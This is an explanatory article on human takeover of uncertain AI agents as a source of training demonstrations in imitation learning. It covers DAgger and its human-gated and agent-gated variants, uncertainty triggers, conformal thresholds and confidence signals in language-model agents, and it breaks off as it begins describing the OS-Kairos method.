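# Human takeover of uncertain AI agents as a source of training demonstrations

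## Imitation learning and the two ways a takeover can start

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and programs that operate a computer, mostly where demonstrating the task is easier than defining a score for doing it well. In the simplest version, all the recording happens before the agent starts work. A later version also records during the work. When the agent meets a situation it cannot handle, a person takes over, and the person's actions are used in the next round of training.

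In an invented example, a software agent files expense claims. It reads the screen, chooses an action, such as clicking a box or typing an amount, then reads the new screen and chooses again. The rule it uses to choose, usually a trained neural network, is its *policy*. After weeks of filing taxi and hotel receipts, it opens an unfamiliar form with a field for deducting meals from a daily allowance. The network still outputs an action, as it would for any input, but the confidence score for that action falls below a limit set by the developers. The score and the limit together form the *trigger*. The agent stops and alerts an employee, who works out the deduction, fills in the field and presses a button to return control (the *handback*). The period when the employee is in control is a *takeover*. The software records each screen and what the employee did on it, and this sequence of situations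 and expert actions is a *demonstration*. At the end of the week, the developers add the new demonstrations to the old ones and retrain the policy. If the retraining works, the agent can fill in the next such form without help.

The agent may also make a *silent error*, in which it types a wrong figure with high confidence. The trigger then doesn't fire, so nobody takes over and the software records no demonstration.

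Many products involve a person without any takeover in this sense. In an approval, the agent proposes an action ("submit the claim for 412 euros") and a person allows or blocks it. In a question to the user, the agent asks for a fact, such as which department should pay, then continues acting. The person performs the actions only in a takeover, so only a takeover yields a demonstration. A refusal marks an action as wrong but doesn't show which action was right. Chernova and Veloso (2009) likewise argued in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* that, in teaching robots, a correction carries more information than a punishment because it contains the action the robot should have taken.

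### Why small errors compound

The simplest way to train on demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded situation. Unlike a spam filter's verdicts, which don't affect which message arrives next, an agent's actions change what it sees next, so a policy that is slightly off soon faces situations that the expert never got into. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent's own actions lead it into is called *covariate shift*.

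*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to fly through forest. The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned policy was less exact, and the drone eventually headed for a tree from closer than the pilot had ever come. It then needed to turn hard, but the training data contained no examples of hard turns.

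Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind may not help a cloned policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy to copy a person's steering in a kart-racing game and found that adding more of the person's laps did not make the policy fall off the track less often. The laps were nearly alike, and the policy learned nothing from them about recovering from its own mistakes.

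The same paper states the classic bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let J be the total expected cost over those steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the *expert* visits. For behaviour cloning,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time. If errors had no after-effects, the learner would make Tε = 0.1 errors on average over the whole task. The bound allows an extra cost of up to T²ε = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100.

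That figure is attainable. Suppose the expert's cost is zero, and a learner that errs once never recovers and incurs a cost of 1 on every step from then on. If the risk of error is the same at every step, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. But ε is an average, so all of the risk may fall on the first step. The learner then has a probability of Tε = 0.1 of erring on that step and incurring a total cost of 100, so the expected extra cost is exactly 10.

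### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to remedy this by collecting expert actions in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. They called the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning on the recordings gives a first policy.
2. The current policy runs and reaches whatever situations its own actions lead to.
3. For each of those situations, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
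4. These pairs join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Step 3 gathers *on-policy data*, meaning data from situations that the agent in training reached by its own actions. Optionally, a weighted coin toss decides at each moment of step 2 whether to use the agent's action or the expert's, with the expert's becoming less likely each round. In the kart game, with a person as the expert and about 1,000 data points per round, the policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

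The bound changes accordingly. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the *learner* visits, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert handles everything after it. For the expense agent, a wrong date in a draft adds one correction, so u is about 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is then at most 0.1, or 0.5 if u is 5. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as sending a claim to the wrong place might, u can be as large as T. The bound is then 10 again, which is no better than behaviour cloning's.

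The figures 10 and 0.1 do not imply a hundredfold gain in practice, because both are worst cases and the two ε measure error on different situations. An error rate of 0.001 may be much easier to reach on the expert's tidy situations than on the messy ones a half-trained policy produces. The full theorem for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

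*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that error can also grow only linearly in T with behaviour cloning. The result holds for training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. It also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy is used for all steps, and that the policy class contains the expert's policy. Under these conditions, having the expert label the learner's own runs does not in general reduce the number of runs the expert must label. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and think the theory's assumptions are too coarse to show why.

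Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied by measuring labelling effort in single labelled situations instead of whole runs. They proved that, by this measure, interactive labelling beats behaviour cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from (again, a small u) and an interactive label doesn't take much more effort than an ordinary one. In simulated movement tasks with a trained network as the expert, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half the labels. Their measure suits takeovers better because a person who takes over acts for a few steps, not the whole task.

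For robots, error may grow even faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, the error of a simple cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or draw their actions from a richer distribution, can avoid this exponential growth. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can avoid it. A program that clicks and types chooses among discrete actions, for which the known growth is at most polynomial.

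### Labelling without the controls

Step 3 of DAgger is easy when the expert is a program, but much harder when the expert is a person. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also tested the method on a Super Mario game, where a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state supplied the correct button presses for every frame. In recent work on language-model agents, the expert is often a stronger model. For example, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small software-engineering models on a larger model's actions in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*.

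In the drone project, the pilot moved a joystick while the policy flew, and the software recorded the pilot's commands without executing them. The pilot could easily choose left or right but had trouble judging how hard to turn, and tended to turn too far, because the drone never responded to the joystick. The pilot also reacted late because the drone did unexpected things. To help, the team drew a line on the video to show where the current command would take the drone, and let the pilot label recordings afterwards at a third of normal speed. Strict DAgger would have kept the policy flying into the trees to collect labels there, so for safety the team let the pilot take over or force a landing before a crash.

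In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured the effect with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. One policy then trained on 40 more demonstrations, and another on 40 of the robot's own runs, which the student had watched at half speed and labelled with a mouse. The first policy succeeded about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own steering through the labelling screen. The correlation between their controller and mouse inputs was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

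Poor labels probably explain only part of that gap. The robot's own runs also took it into positions where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which is harder to learn. In grid-world simulations with a perfect simulated supervisor, Laskey and colleagues also found that on-policy labels clearly helped a simple linear policy, but a more expressive policy did as well without them. DAgger's early successes, the kart and the drone, both used linear controllers, the kind of policy that stood to gain most from on-policy labels.

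The optional coin toss still leaves the human with only intermittent control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people steer by feedback, and that a driver whose commands reach the wheels only some of the time experiences something like a lag in the steering. Pilots in a similar position over-correct, and the aircraft starts to oscillate. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also criticizes constant switching between policy and expert.

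In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges that the vehicle has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, brings the vehicle back to safety and keeps sole control until manually returning it to the policy. Only the steps under the person's control enter the training data. At the end of each round, the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a road with parked cars to weave between. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled steps of human driving, and added roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behaviour cloning or DAgger, whose performance became erratic in the later rounds, when the person's share of control had shrunk. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the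 road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger had no collisions and stayed on the road. The car test used five obstacle layouts, which is far too few to rank the methods, and Kelly and colleagues treat its results as a hint. HG-DAgger is still in use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses it to test whether compounding errors explain why robots do better when they commit to longer sequences of actions.

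DAgger's bound depends on having a label for every situation the learner visits. HG-DAgger gives this up, because it gets no label where the person saw no reason to step in. A takeover also starts in a situation the agent reached, but from the second step on, the person's own actions determine what comes next, so only the first situation in a takeover is strictly on-policy.

### Who decides when a takeover starts

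HG-DAgger is *human-gated*, meaning that a person watches the agent and decides when to take over. The expense agent in the opening example is *agent-gated* (called "robot-gated" in robotics papers), because its own trigger starts the takeover. After the person takes over, both kinds of system can work the same way.

Human gating requires constant attention. An employee supervising the expense agent would have to watch it fill in every form, which saves little effort over filling in the forms by hand. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out wherever a person cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Even where that is possible, people step in late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a simulated car, and unplanned delays arose because people sometimes missed the moment to intervene, or saw the mistake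 and waited to see whether the car would recover.

A late takeover also teaches the wrong lesson: if the person grabs the wheel just before hitting a tree, the policy learns how to avoid hitting a tree and may learn nothing about staying on the path. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by running HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot, with a trained policy as the expert, and varying only how late the expert stepped in. On datasets of equal size, the average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. A real person's delays are less regular than a simulated expert's, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

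Agent gating frees the person to do other work, so one employee could serve many expense agents. It assumes that the agent can stop and wait. A half-finished form can wait an hour, but a drone flying between trees cannot pause for long. Above all, agent gating needs a signal of the agent's doubt that rises when the agent is about to go wrong. Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based autonomy and the later ThriftyDAgger both use such signals. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, their survey of robot learning, that ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of how novel and how risky a situation is.

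Who starts the takeover also affects what the agent can learn. A person watching the screen or the road can catch a mistake the agent makes confidently. An agent-gated system misses it because the agent hands over control only when it is uncertain. No one then demonstrates the right action, and retraining on takeovers alone leaves the mistake in the policy.

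## How robots decide when to ask for a takeover

In 2009, Chernova and Veloso used two signals of uncertainty in their confidence-based autonomy, because a robot can need help in two kinds of situation. The situation may be *unfamiliar*, resembling nothing in the demonstrations, or *ambiguous*, resembling several demonstrations in which the teacher did different things.

Their policy is a classifier, which picks one of a few actions and gives a confidence for its choice. If the confidence is below a threshold, the robot stops and asks for a demonstration. To set the threshold, the software trains the classifier on part of the demonstrations, tests it on the rest and averages its confidence in the wrong answers. Each boundary between actions has its own threshold. The robot also asks when a situation is unfamiliar, meaning that its distance from the nearest demonstrated situation is more than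 three times the average gap between neighbouring demonstrations. Confidence alone would miss some unfamiliar situations. If the training points form a ring, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where the teacher has shown nothing.

In a driving simulator, one of the two authors taught a car to weave through slower traffic. Each demonstration was one action in one situation. When the teacher chose what to demonstrate, training took 1,300 demonstrations, and the finished policy was touching other cars for 2.7% of a test drive. When the car used the adjustable thresholds to decide when to ask, it stopped asking after 504 demonstrations and was touching other cars for 1.9% of the drive. With a single fixed threshold, the best of several tried by hand, it needed 1,008 demonstrations, and the figure was 3.8%.

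Most of the remaining collisions happened when the car merged too close to another one, and by then it had stopped asking for help. Only corrections eliminated these collisions. When the teacher also watched the car and corrected its mistakes, the collision rate fell to zero after 703 demonstrations, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations. Corrections without requests also brought the rate to zero, after only 547 demonstrations, but the car had 278 collisions during training instead of 188. These results all come from one teacher, who knew how the algorithm worked.

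### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

A steering angle is not a choice from a short list, and a network that outputs a single angle gives no confidence with it. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore trained a second network to predict when the first would depart from the expert. Their method, SafeDAgger, labels a situation s unsafe if

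‖π(s) − π\*(s)‖² > τ,

where π(s) is the policy's steering angle, π\*(s) is the expert's and τ is a fixed limit. The second network learns to predict this label from the camera image, so it can judge a situation without asking the expert. When it predicts "unsafe", the expert drives, and only those situations enter the training data. Both networks retrain after each round. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and produced a car that drove more laps without a crash. Zhang and Cho argue that the second network has the easier job, since it may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

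How dangerous it is for a robot to disagree with the expert depends on its surroundings. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out that a difference in steering that is harmless in the open can cause a crash next to a wall. A single threshold τ is therefore too strict in the open, too lax near the wall, or both.

EnsembleDAgger adds another measure of doubt, which is how much the outputs of several networks trained on the same task differ. Suppose five networks propose steering angles on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). On a familiar road they propose 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, which gives a variance of 0.0002. On an unfamiliar road, where the training data does not constrain their proposals, they propose −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a variance of about 0.11. The policy may act only if the variance is below one limit and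 the distance between the average proposal and the expert's action is below another.

The second condition requires the expert's action, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert as supplying an action at every step. A program can do this, but an employee who is busy elsewhere can't, so in practice only the variance can trigger a human takeover. Menda and colleagues use variance as a stand-in for danger because they assume that experts avoid dangerous situations. Demonstrations would then contain few of these situations, so an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be dangerous. In a simulation of balancing a pendulum, with a control program as the expert, the variance rule let the learner act in situations close to its training data. The disagreement rule also let it act in scattered situations where it agreed with the expert by chance.

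Variance fails when a task has more than one good solution. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side and the demonstrations show both, three of the five networks may propose 0.5 and two may propose −0.5. The variance is 0.24, more than twice that of the unfamiliar road, although every proposal is fine. Chernova and Veloso had already encountered a similar problem. When a teacher goes left or right at random, the robot's confidence in that region stays low, so it keeps asking for help.

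Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) measured how much this matters in *Diff-DAgger*. Their simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, and its experts were two policies trained by trial and error, one that preferred to turn the block clockwise and one that preferred anticlockwise. In 100 test runs after training on a single expert, an ensemble asked for help in every run that was going to fail, but also in 89% of those that were going to succeed. After training on both experts, it asked in only 29% of the failing runs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the threshold is set. It is based on the variance on the training data, which is high wherever the two experts differ, so a variance that should trigger a request for help no longer stands out.

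### The training loss of a diffusion policy

Lee and colleagues' own trigger works for diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of robot movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the software adds noise to an expert's movements, and the network learns to remove it. The training loss is the squared error of the network's predictions.

Diff-DAgger repeats this exercise while the robot works, using the robot's own plan. It adds noise to the plan, measures the error in the network's prediction (the loss) and averages it over 512 random draws. A plan that resembles what an expert did in a similar situation gives a low loss whether it goes left or right, because the network has learned both. In most of the tasks, the robot asks for help if the loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on the training data for two steps in a row. The expert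 then finishes the task.

On the block task with two experts, Diff-DAgger requested a takeover in every failing run and made no request in 52% of the successful ones. On a harder task, plugging in a charger, it requested a takeover in 68% of failing runs and made no request in 82% of successful ones, compared with 22% and 27% for the ensemble. After retraining on the takeovers, the image-based charger policy succeeded in 84% of test runs, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning on the same number of demonstrations and 37% for the ensemble. A bad trigger can therefore produce a worse policy than no trigger.

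The experts in those simulations were motion planners and trained policies. Lee and colleagues also ran two tasks on a real arm, with a person taking over through a virtual-reality controller. Their method succeeded at stacking cubes in 80% of attempts, compared with 60% for behaviour cloning, and at loading bread into a toaster in 95%, compared with 80%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The researchers did not test the ensemble methods on the real arm.

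A low loss means only that the robot's plan looks like the training data, and a typical plan can still fail.

### ThriftyDAgger and the chance of success

Many tasks have a bottleneck that every demonstration passes through, where the robot can easily fail even though the situation is familiar. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of moving a fork close to someone's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects next to it. Under its method, the robot therefore asks for a takeover when a situation is either unfamiliar or risky.

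Novelty is the ensemble variance again. Five networks train on different random samples of the demonstrations. If π_k(s)_j is component j of the action that network k proposes, and an action has d components, then

Novelty(s) = (1/d) Σ_j Var_k[π_k(s)_j].

Risk comes from an estimate of the chance that the robot will finish the task if it carries on alone:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[ Σ_{t′ ≥ t} γ^(t′−t) · 1_G(s_t′) ], and Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a).

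Here 1_G(s) is 1 if the task is complete in situation s and 0 otherwise, and Q̂ is a network's estimate of Q. The discount γ is 0.9999, so a success 175 steps away (the maximum run length in the main experiment) still counts for 0.98. The network learns to output 1 when the task is complete and otherwise γ times its own estimate for the next situation. Over many updates, the outcomes of runs come to affect the estimates for the steps that led to them. Training requires a reliable way to tell that a task has succeeded, as well as regular test runs in which the robot acts alone. The estimate only has to separate risky situations from the rest, so it doesn't have to be exact.

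With π_r for the robot's policy and π_h for the person's, control changes hands by two rules:

- The person takes over if Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, π_r(s)) > β_h.
- The robot resumes if ‖π_r(s) − π_h(s)‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, π_r(s)) < β_r.

During a takeover the person's actions are available, so the rule for returning control to the robot can use the actual disagreement between their actions instead of an estimate. This rule also has a stricter risk limit than the rule for requesting a takeover. The idea builds on LazyDAgger, an earlier extension of SafeDAgger with asymmetric thresholds.

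The software computes the four limits and updates them as training goes on. The user sets a budget α_h, the share of steps at which the robot may ask. The entry limits δ_h and β_h are the (1 − α_h) quantiles of novelty and risk over all the situations the robot's policy has visited. With a budget of 0.01 and 10,000 past situations, a takeover starts when either signal is higher than in about 9,900 of them. For returning control to the robot, β_r is the median risk and δ_r is the average disagreement in the situations where the person acted. Hoque and colleagues budget the number of requests because every switch adds time in their formula for a supervisor's burden. They tested the method with people who each supervised three simulated robots.

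In the peg-insertion test, novelty started a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, both close to the budget. But a quantile fixes how often the robot asks for help, so a policy that needs help at a tenth of its steps has the same budget as one that hardly needs any.

### Peg insertion and cable routing

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A person took over through the keyboard, and the simulation waited for each key press. Every interactive method started from the same 30 human demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. Behaviour cloning used 45 demonstrations instead. Afterwards, each policy made 100 attempts without human help.

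| Method | Successes in 100 attempts | Takeovers per successful training run | Human actions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 6,840 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 0.79 | 5,242 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 0.99 | 3,623 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1.49 | 4,392 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 3,683 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 4,227 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | none | 4,004 |

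ThriftyDAgger beat even the human-gated HG-DAgger. Its takeovers were few but long, and the person performed 4,153 actions for it, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger, excluding the initial demonstrations. Some of ThriftyDAgger's lead may therefore come from the extra data and not from better timing. The amount of data can't explain the whole lead, because the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty also had more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse.

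The lead over HG-DAgger is 16 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 29 points based on chance variation in 100 attempts. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. The action totals are consistent with a single training run of 10,000 steps for each method, and a second run with another person at the keyboard could have given a different result.

The other test used a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs and saw the scene only through a camera. People demonstrated the task and took over through the robot's hand controls. Without help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, but this difference is far too small to rank them. Behaviour cloning failed every time. When a person could take over, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 attempts. ThriftyDAgger again used slightly more human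 actions per run, 15.2 against 13.9. The safest conclusion is that letting the robot decide when to ask for help can work about as well as having a person watch throughout.

A trigger can also be trained to increase success without estimating how likely success is. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a small extra network that decides when a navigation policy should ask for help. The network is rewarded for reaching the goal and penalised for each request. Without help, the policy reached the goal in 52% of simulated runs. With a route-planning program as the expert and no penalty, success rose to 96%, but the expert handled 71% of the path. A moderate penalty gave 91% success with the expert handling 30%, and a heavy penalty gave 62% success with the expert handling 13%. In a simulated building that was new to the system, success was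 93% with a real person helping and 7% without help. These results concern only the trigger, because the navigation policy was not retrained.

### Learning when a person would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object to using uncertainty as a trigger at all. They plotted an ensemble's variance along two drives in a simulator. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert saw a need to step in, but the variance stayed below the threshold. In the other, the policy was already good enough to take a curve safely, but the variance still triggered a request for help. Two drives can only illustrate the problem. The more general argument is that networks that have learned the same wrong reaction from the same data will agree on it.

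Their alternative is to learn from a person's own decisions to step in. HG-DAgger already did a little of this, since it also learns a safety threshold on uncertainty, as Gao and colleagues mention in their survey. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, or AIM, goes further and learns the whole signal. It begins with one or two human-gated runs. Then it trains a network Q(s, a) on the situations in which the expert acted, by minimising

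(Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)².

Here a_h is the expert's action, a_r is the action the current policy would take, and f is 1 if the two differ by more than a limit ε and 0 otherwise. The expert's actions get values near −1, and clear departures from them get values near 1. Another training term ties the value of each action to the highest value in the next situation, so a mistake a few steps ahead raises the value now. The robot asks for a takeover when Q is above the 95th percentile of the Q values from situations it has handled alone.

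Like SafeDAgger, AIM learns to predict disagreement with the expert, but it also looks ahead, which seems to explain much of its success. In the driving simulator, AIM reached its destination in 82% of test runs, nearly as often as the expert (84%). Without the look ahead, its success rate was 57%, similar to those of ThriftyDAgger (58%), EnsembleDAgger (60%) and HG-DAgger (61%). In a maze of rooms, AIM succeeded in 63% of runs using about 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42% using 2,000. The results are averages over the best checkpoints from five training runs.

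The expert in all of these experiments was a trained network, not a person. In the opening runs it stepped in exactly when its action differed from the policy's by more than ε, so AIM had to learn a rule of the same form as its own training target. Real people step in for other reasons, and often late. The comparison with HG-DAgger also depends on how one counts effort. Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps that needed the expert's attention. HG-DAgger spent its budget on every step the expert watched and got about 900 expert actions, whereas AIM got about 1,900. This is a fair way to measure a person's time, but it doesn't show that AIM picks better moments than a person would.

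### Task progress and a memory of good runs

Most of these signals depend on the policy, so developers must recompute or retrain them whenever the policy changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, look at the task instead. They use Robometer-4B, an existing model that watches the video so far, reads the instruction and estimates progress between 0 and 1. The robot calls a person in either of two cases:

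- Progress is falling, as when the gripper drops an object. Over the last 75 estimates, the rank correlation between progress and time is below −0.9, and progress is at least 0.05 below its recent peak.
- Progress has stalled, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. Over the last 225 estimates, the rank correlation is below 0.

A rank correlation of 1 means progress rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step. The size condition in the first case keeps tiny fluctuations from setting off the alarm.

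Li and colleagues tested the trigger on four simulated household tasks, with 150 runs each. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs in which it fired and the share of successful runs in which it didn't. On every task, its best score was at least 0.96 and higher than those of all five rival triggers, including ThriftyDAgger's and Diff-DAgger's. The trigger could reach 0.80 when it fired, on average, 18% to 22% of the way through the maximum run length, but it reached 0.95 only when it fired later, at 30% to 45%.

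The settings carried over to new tasks only if the developers had tuned them on several tasks. With settings tuned on four tasks, balanced accuracy fell by 1.3 points on one unseen task and rose by 0.4 points on another. Settings tuned on a single task were unreliable on others.

A real robot arm then used the same settings, with a human operator replacing the trained model that served as the expert in simulation. The table gives the arm's success rates when working without help, both before any takeovers and after two rounds of retraining.

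| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 5 points, and most of the gaps amount to two or three attempts. A more telling difference is that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often interrupted runs that were going well, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. But Reward-DAgger reacts only once a failure has begun, so a robot that keeps missing a grasp may go on for several seconds before it asks for help. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

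*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) returns to the older idea of comparing the robot's current situation with the demonstrations. Its two-armed robot plans 100 movements at a time, and a robot that has drifted off course can go on producing smooth plans that no longer fit the scene. AutoIntervene keeps a memory of every run in the training data. Several times a second, it finds the moments in memory whose camera images best match the current ones, then compares the first 40 planned movements with the movements that followed those moments. A poor visual match or an unusual plan counts as a rejection, and two rejections in a row bring in the operator. While the robot is in control, the search covers only nearby stages of the task, because a towel can look much the same before and after a fold but need different movements.

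The limits are the 5th percentile of visual similarity and the 95th percentile of the plan's distance from the remembered movements, both measured on six expert demonstrations kept out of training. On seven real tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box with a lid, average success rose from 31% to 80% after two rounds of human takeovers. When the operator chose when to take over and give back control, the same procedure reached 69%, with 180 seconds of operator control per task instead of 123. The operator's timing still gave the better policy on two of the seven tasks. Ten more full demonstrations per task brought success to only 56%.

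In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved the box by 5 cm so that the policy would fail to grasp it. AutoIntervene called the operator every time and interrupted none of ten normal runs. Their version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures and interrupted 80% of the normal runs. Without the visual check, AutoIntervene caught none of the failures, because the plan still looked normal. The test covered only one task and one kind of disturbance, and Tang and Zhi had adapted the other triggers to a type of policy they weren't designed for.

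### What a threshold can guarantee

Most of these methods set their thresholds at a percentile of past values. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, turns such a percentile into a guarantee. The developers take n successful runs that played no part in training and note the highest doubt score in each. They sort these n scores and use the one in position k as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

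and α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the next successful run arises under the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It lands above the threshold in at most five of them, so at most 5% of successful runs will contain a needless request.

The scores must describe whole runs. If a threshold allows a false alarm at 1% of steps, and the steps are independent, a 200-step run has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. In practice, neighbouring steps resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but a per-step rate is still a poor guide to how often the operator will be called.

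The guarantee limits needless requests but not missed failures. A random doubt score would also satisfy it, and would catch about 5% of the failures. To limit misses in the same way, developers need a set of failed runs, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect. With only six runs, the formula also can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in seven. AutoIntervene uses six runs and takes its percentiles over single moments, so its thresholds are sensible but don't have this guarantee.

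Retraining breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same, because a new policy gets into different situations and produces different scores. In their simulations, Li and colleagues collected 50 new runs after every round to recalibrate three of the triggers they compared with their own. They left these three out of the real-robot tests, where calibration on 20 runs was highly unstable.

Online conformal prediction does not need a fixed calibration set. The software predicts a range for the expert's next action, then widens the range if the action falls outside it and narrows the range if the action falls inside. This keeps the long-run miss rate near a chosen level even as conditions change. The usual version needs the expert's action at every step, but in a takeover system that action is known only while the expert is acting. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends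 the technique to this intermittent feedback. Its method, ConformalDAgger, uses the resulting uncertainty to detect when the expert has begun to do the task differently, and then requests more demonstrations. Misses can still cluster just after a change because the guarantee applies only to the long-run average.

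## Confidence signals in language-model agents and whether they come in time

At each step, a language-model agent reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes some reasoning followed by an action, such as a search query, a line of code or a tap at certain screen coordinates. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. To gauge its confidence, developers can read those probabilities or instruct the agent to add a number for how sure it is.

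### Where a confidence score can come from

*Stated confidence* is the number an agent writes when instructed to rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100 and alongside each action. It works with any model, but its meaning depends on what the agent is asked to rate. An agent may be right to give 90 to "this search will find something useful" and 20 to "I will finish the task".

*Token probabilities* can be used without asking the agent how confident it is. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a step. It is about 1.1 for a four-token action if every token had a probability of 0.9, and about 1.9 if one of the four had a probability of only 0.1. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens, whichever one the agent picks. Both measures can mislead, because an agent that could word the same search in five ways gives each wording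 a low probability, even if it is sure what to search for. Both also require access to the token distributions, which developers have for open-weight models (those anyone can download) but usually not for commercial ones.

*Agreement between runs* means doing the same task several times and checking how often the answers match. Eight runs take eight times as much computation, and the answers can't be compared until the runs finish. Some tasks also can't be repeated this way. An expense agent, for example, can't submit the same claim eight times to compare the results.

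*Trained predictors* learn a score from past runs. They differ mainly in what they predict, which may be a stronger model's assessment of the action, the outcome of the run, the benefit of stepping in, or the moment when a user would take over.

### OS-Kairos and its stand-in for the human

On a phone, one wrong tap can ruin the rest of a task. In a pilot for *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, an existing agent that operates a phone from screenshots, on 350 instructions involving vague requests, pop-ups, missing permissions and similar trouble. On its own, the agent got 59% of steps right but completed only 17% of tasks. With help at every step from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, it got 87% of steps right and completed 62% of tasks. Constant help defeats the purpose of having an agent, so the team trained the agent to predict which steps it needed help with.

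1. The team assembled 1,000 instructions for about a dozen phone apps.
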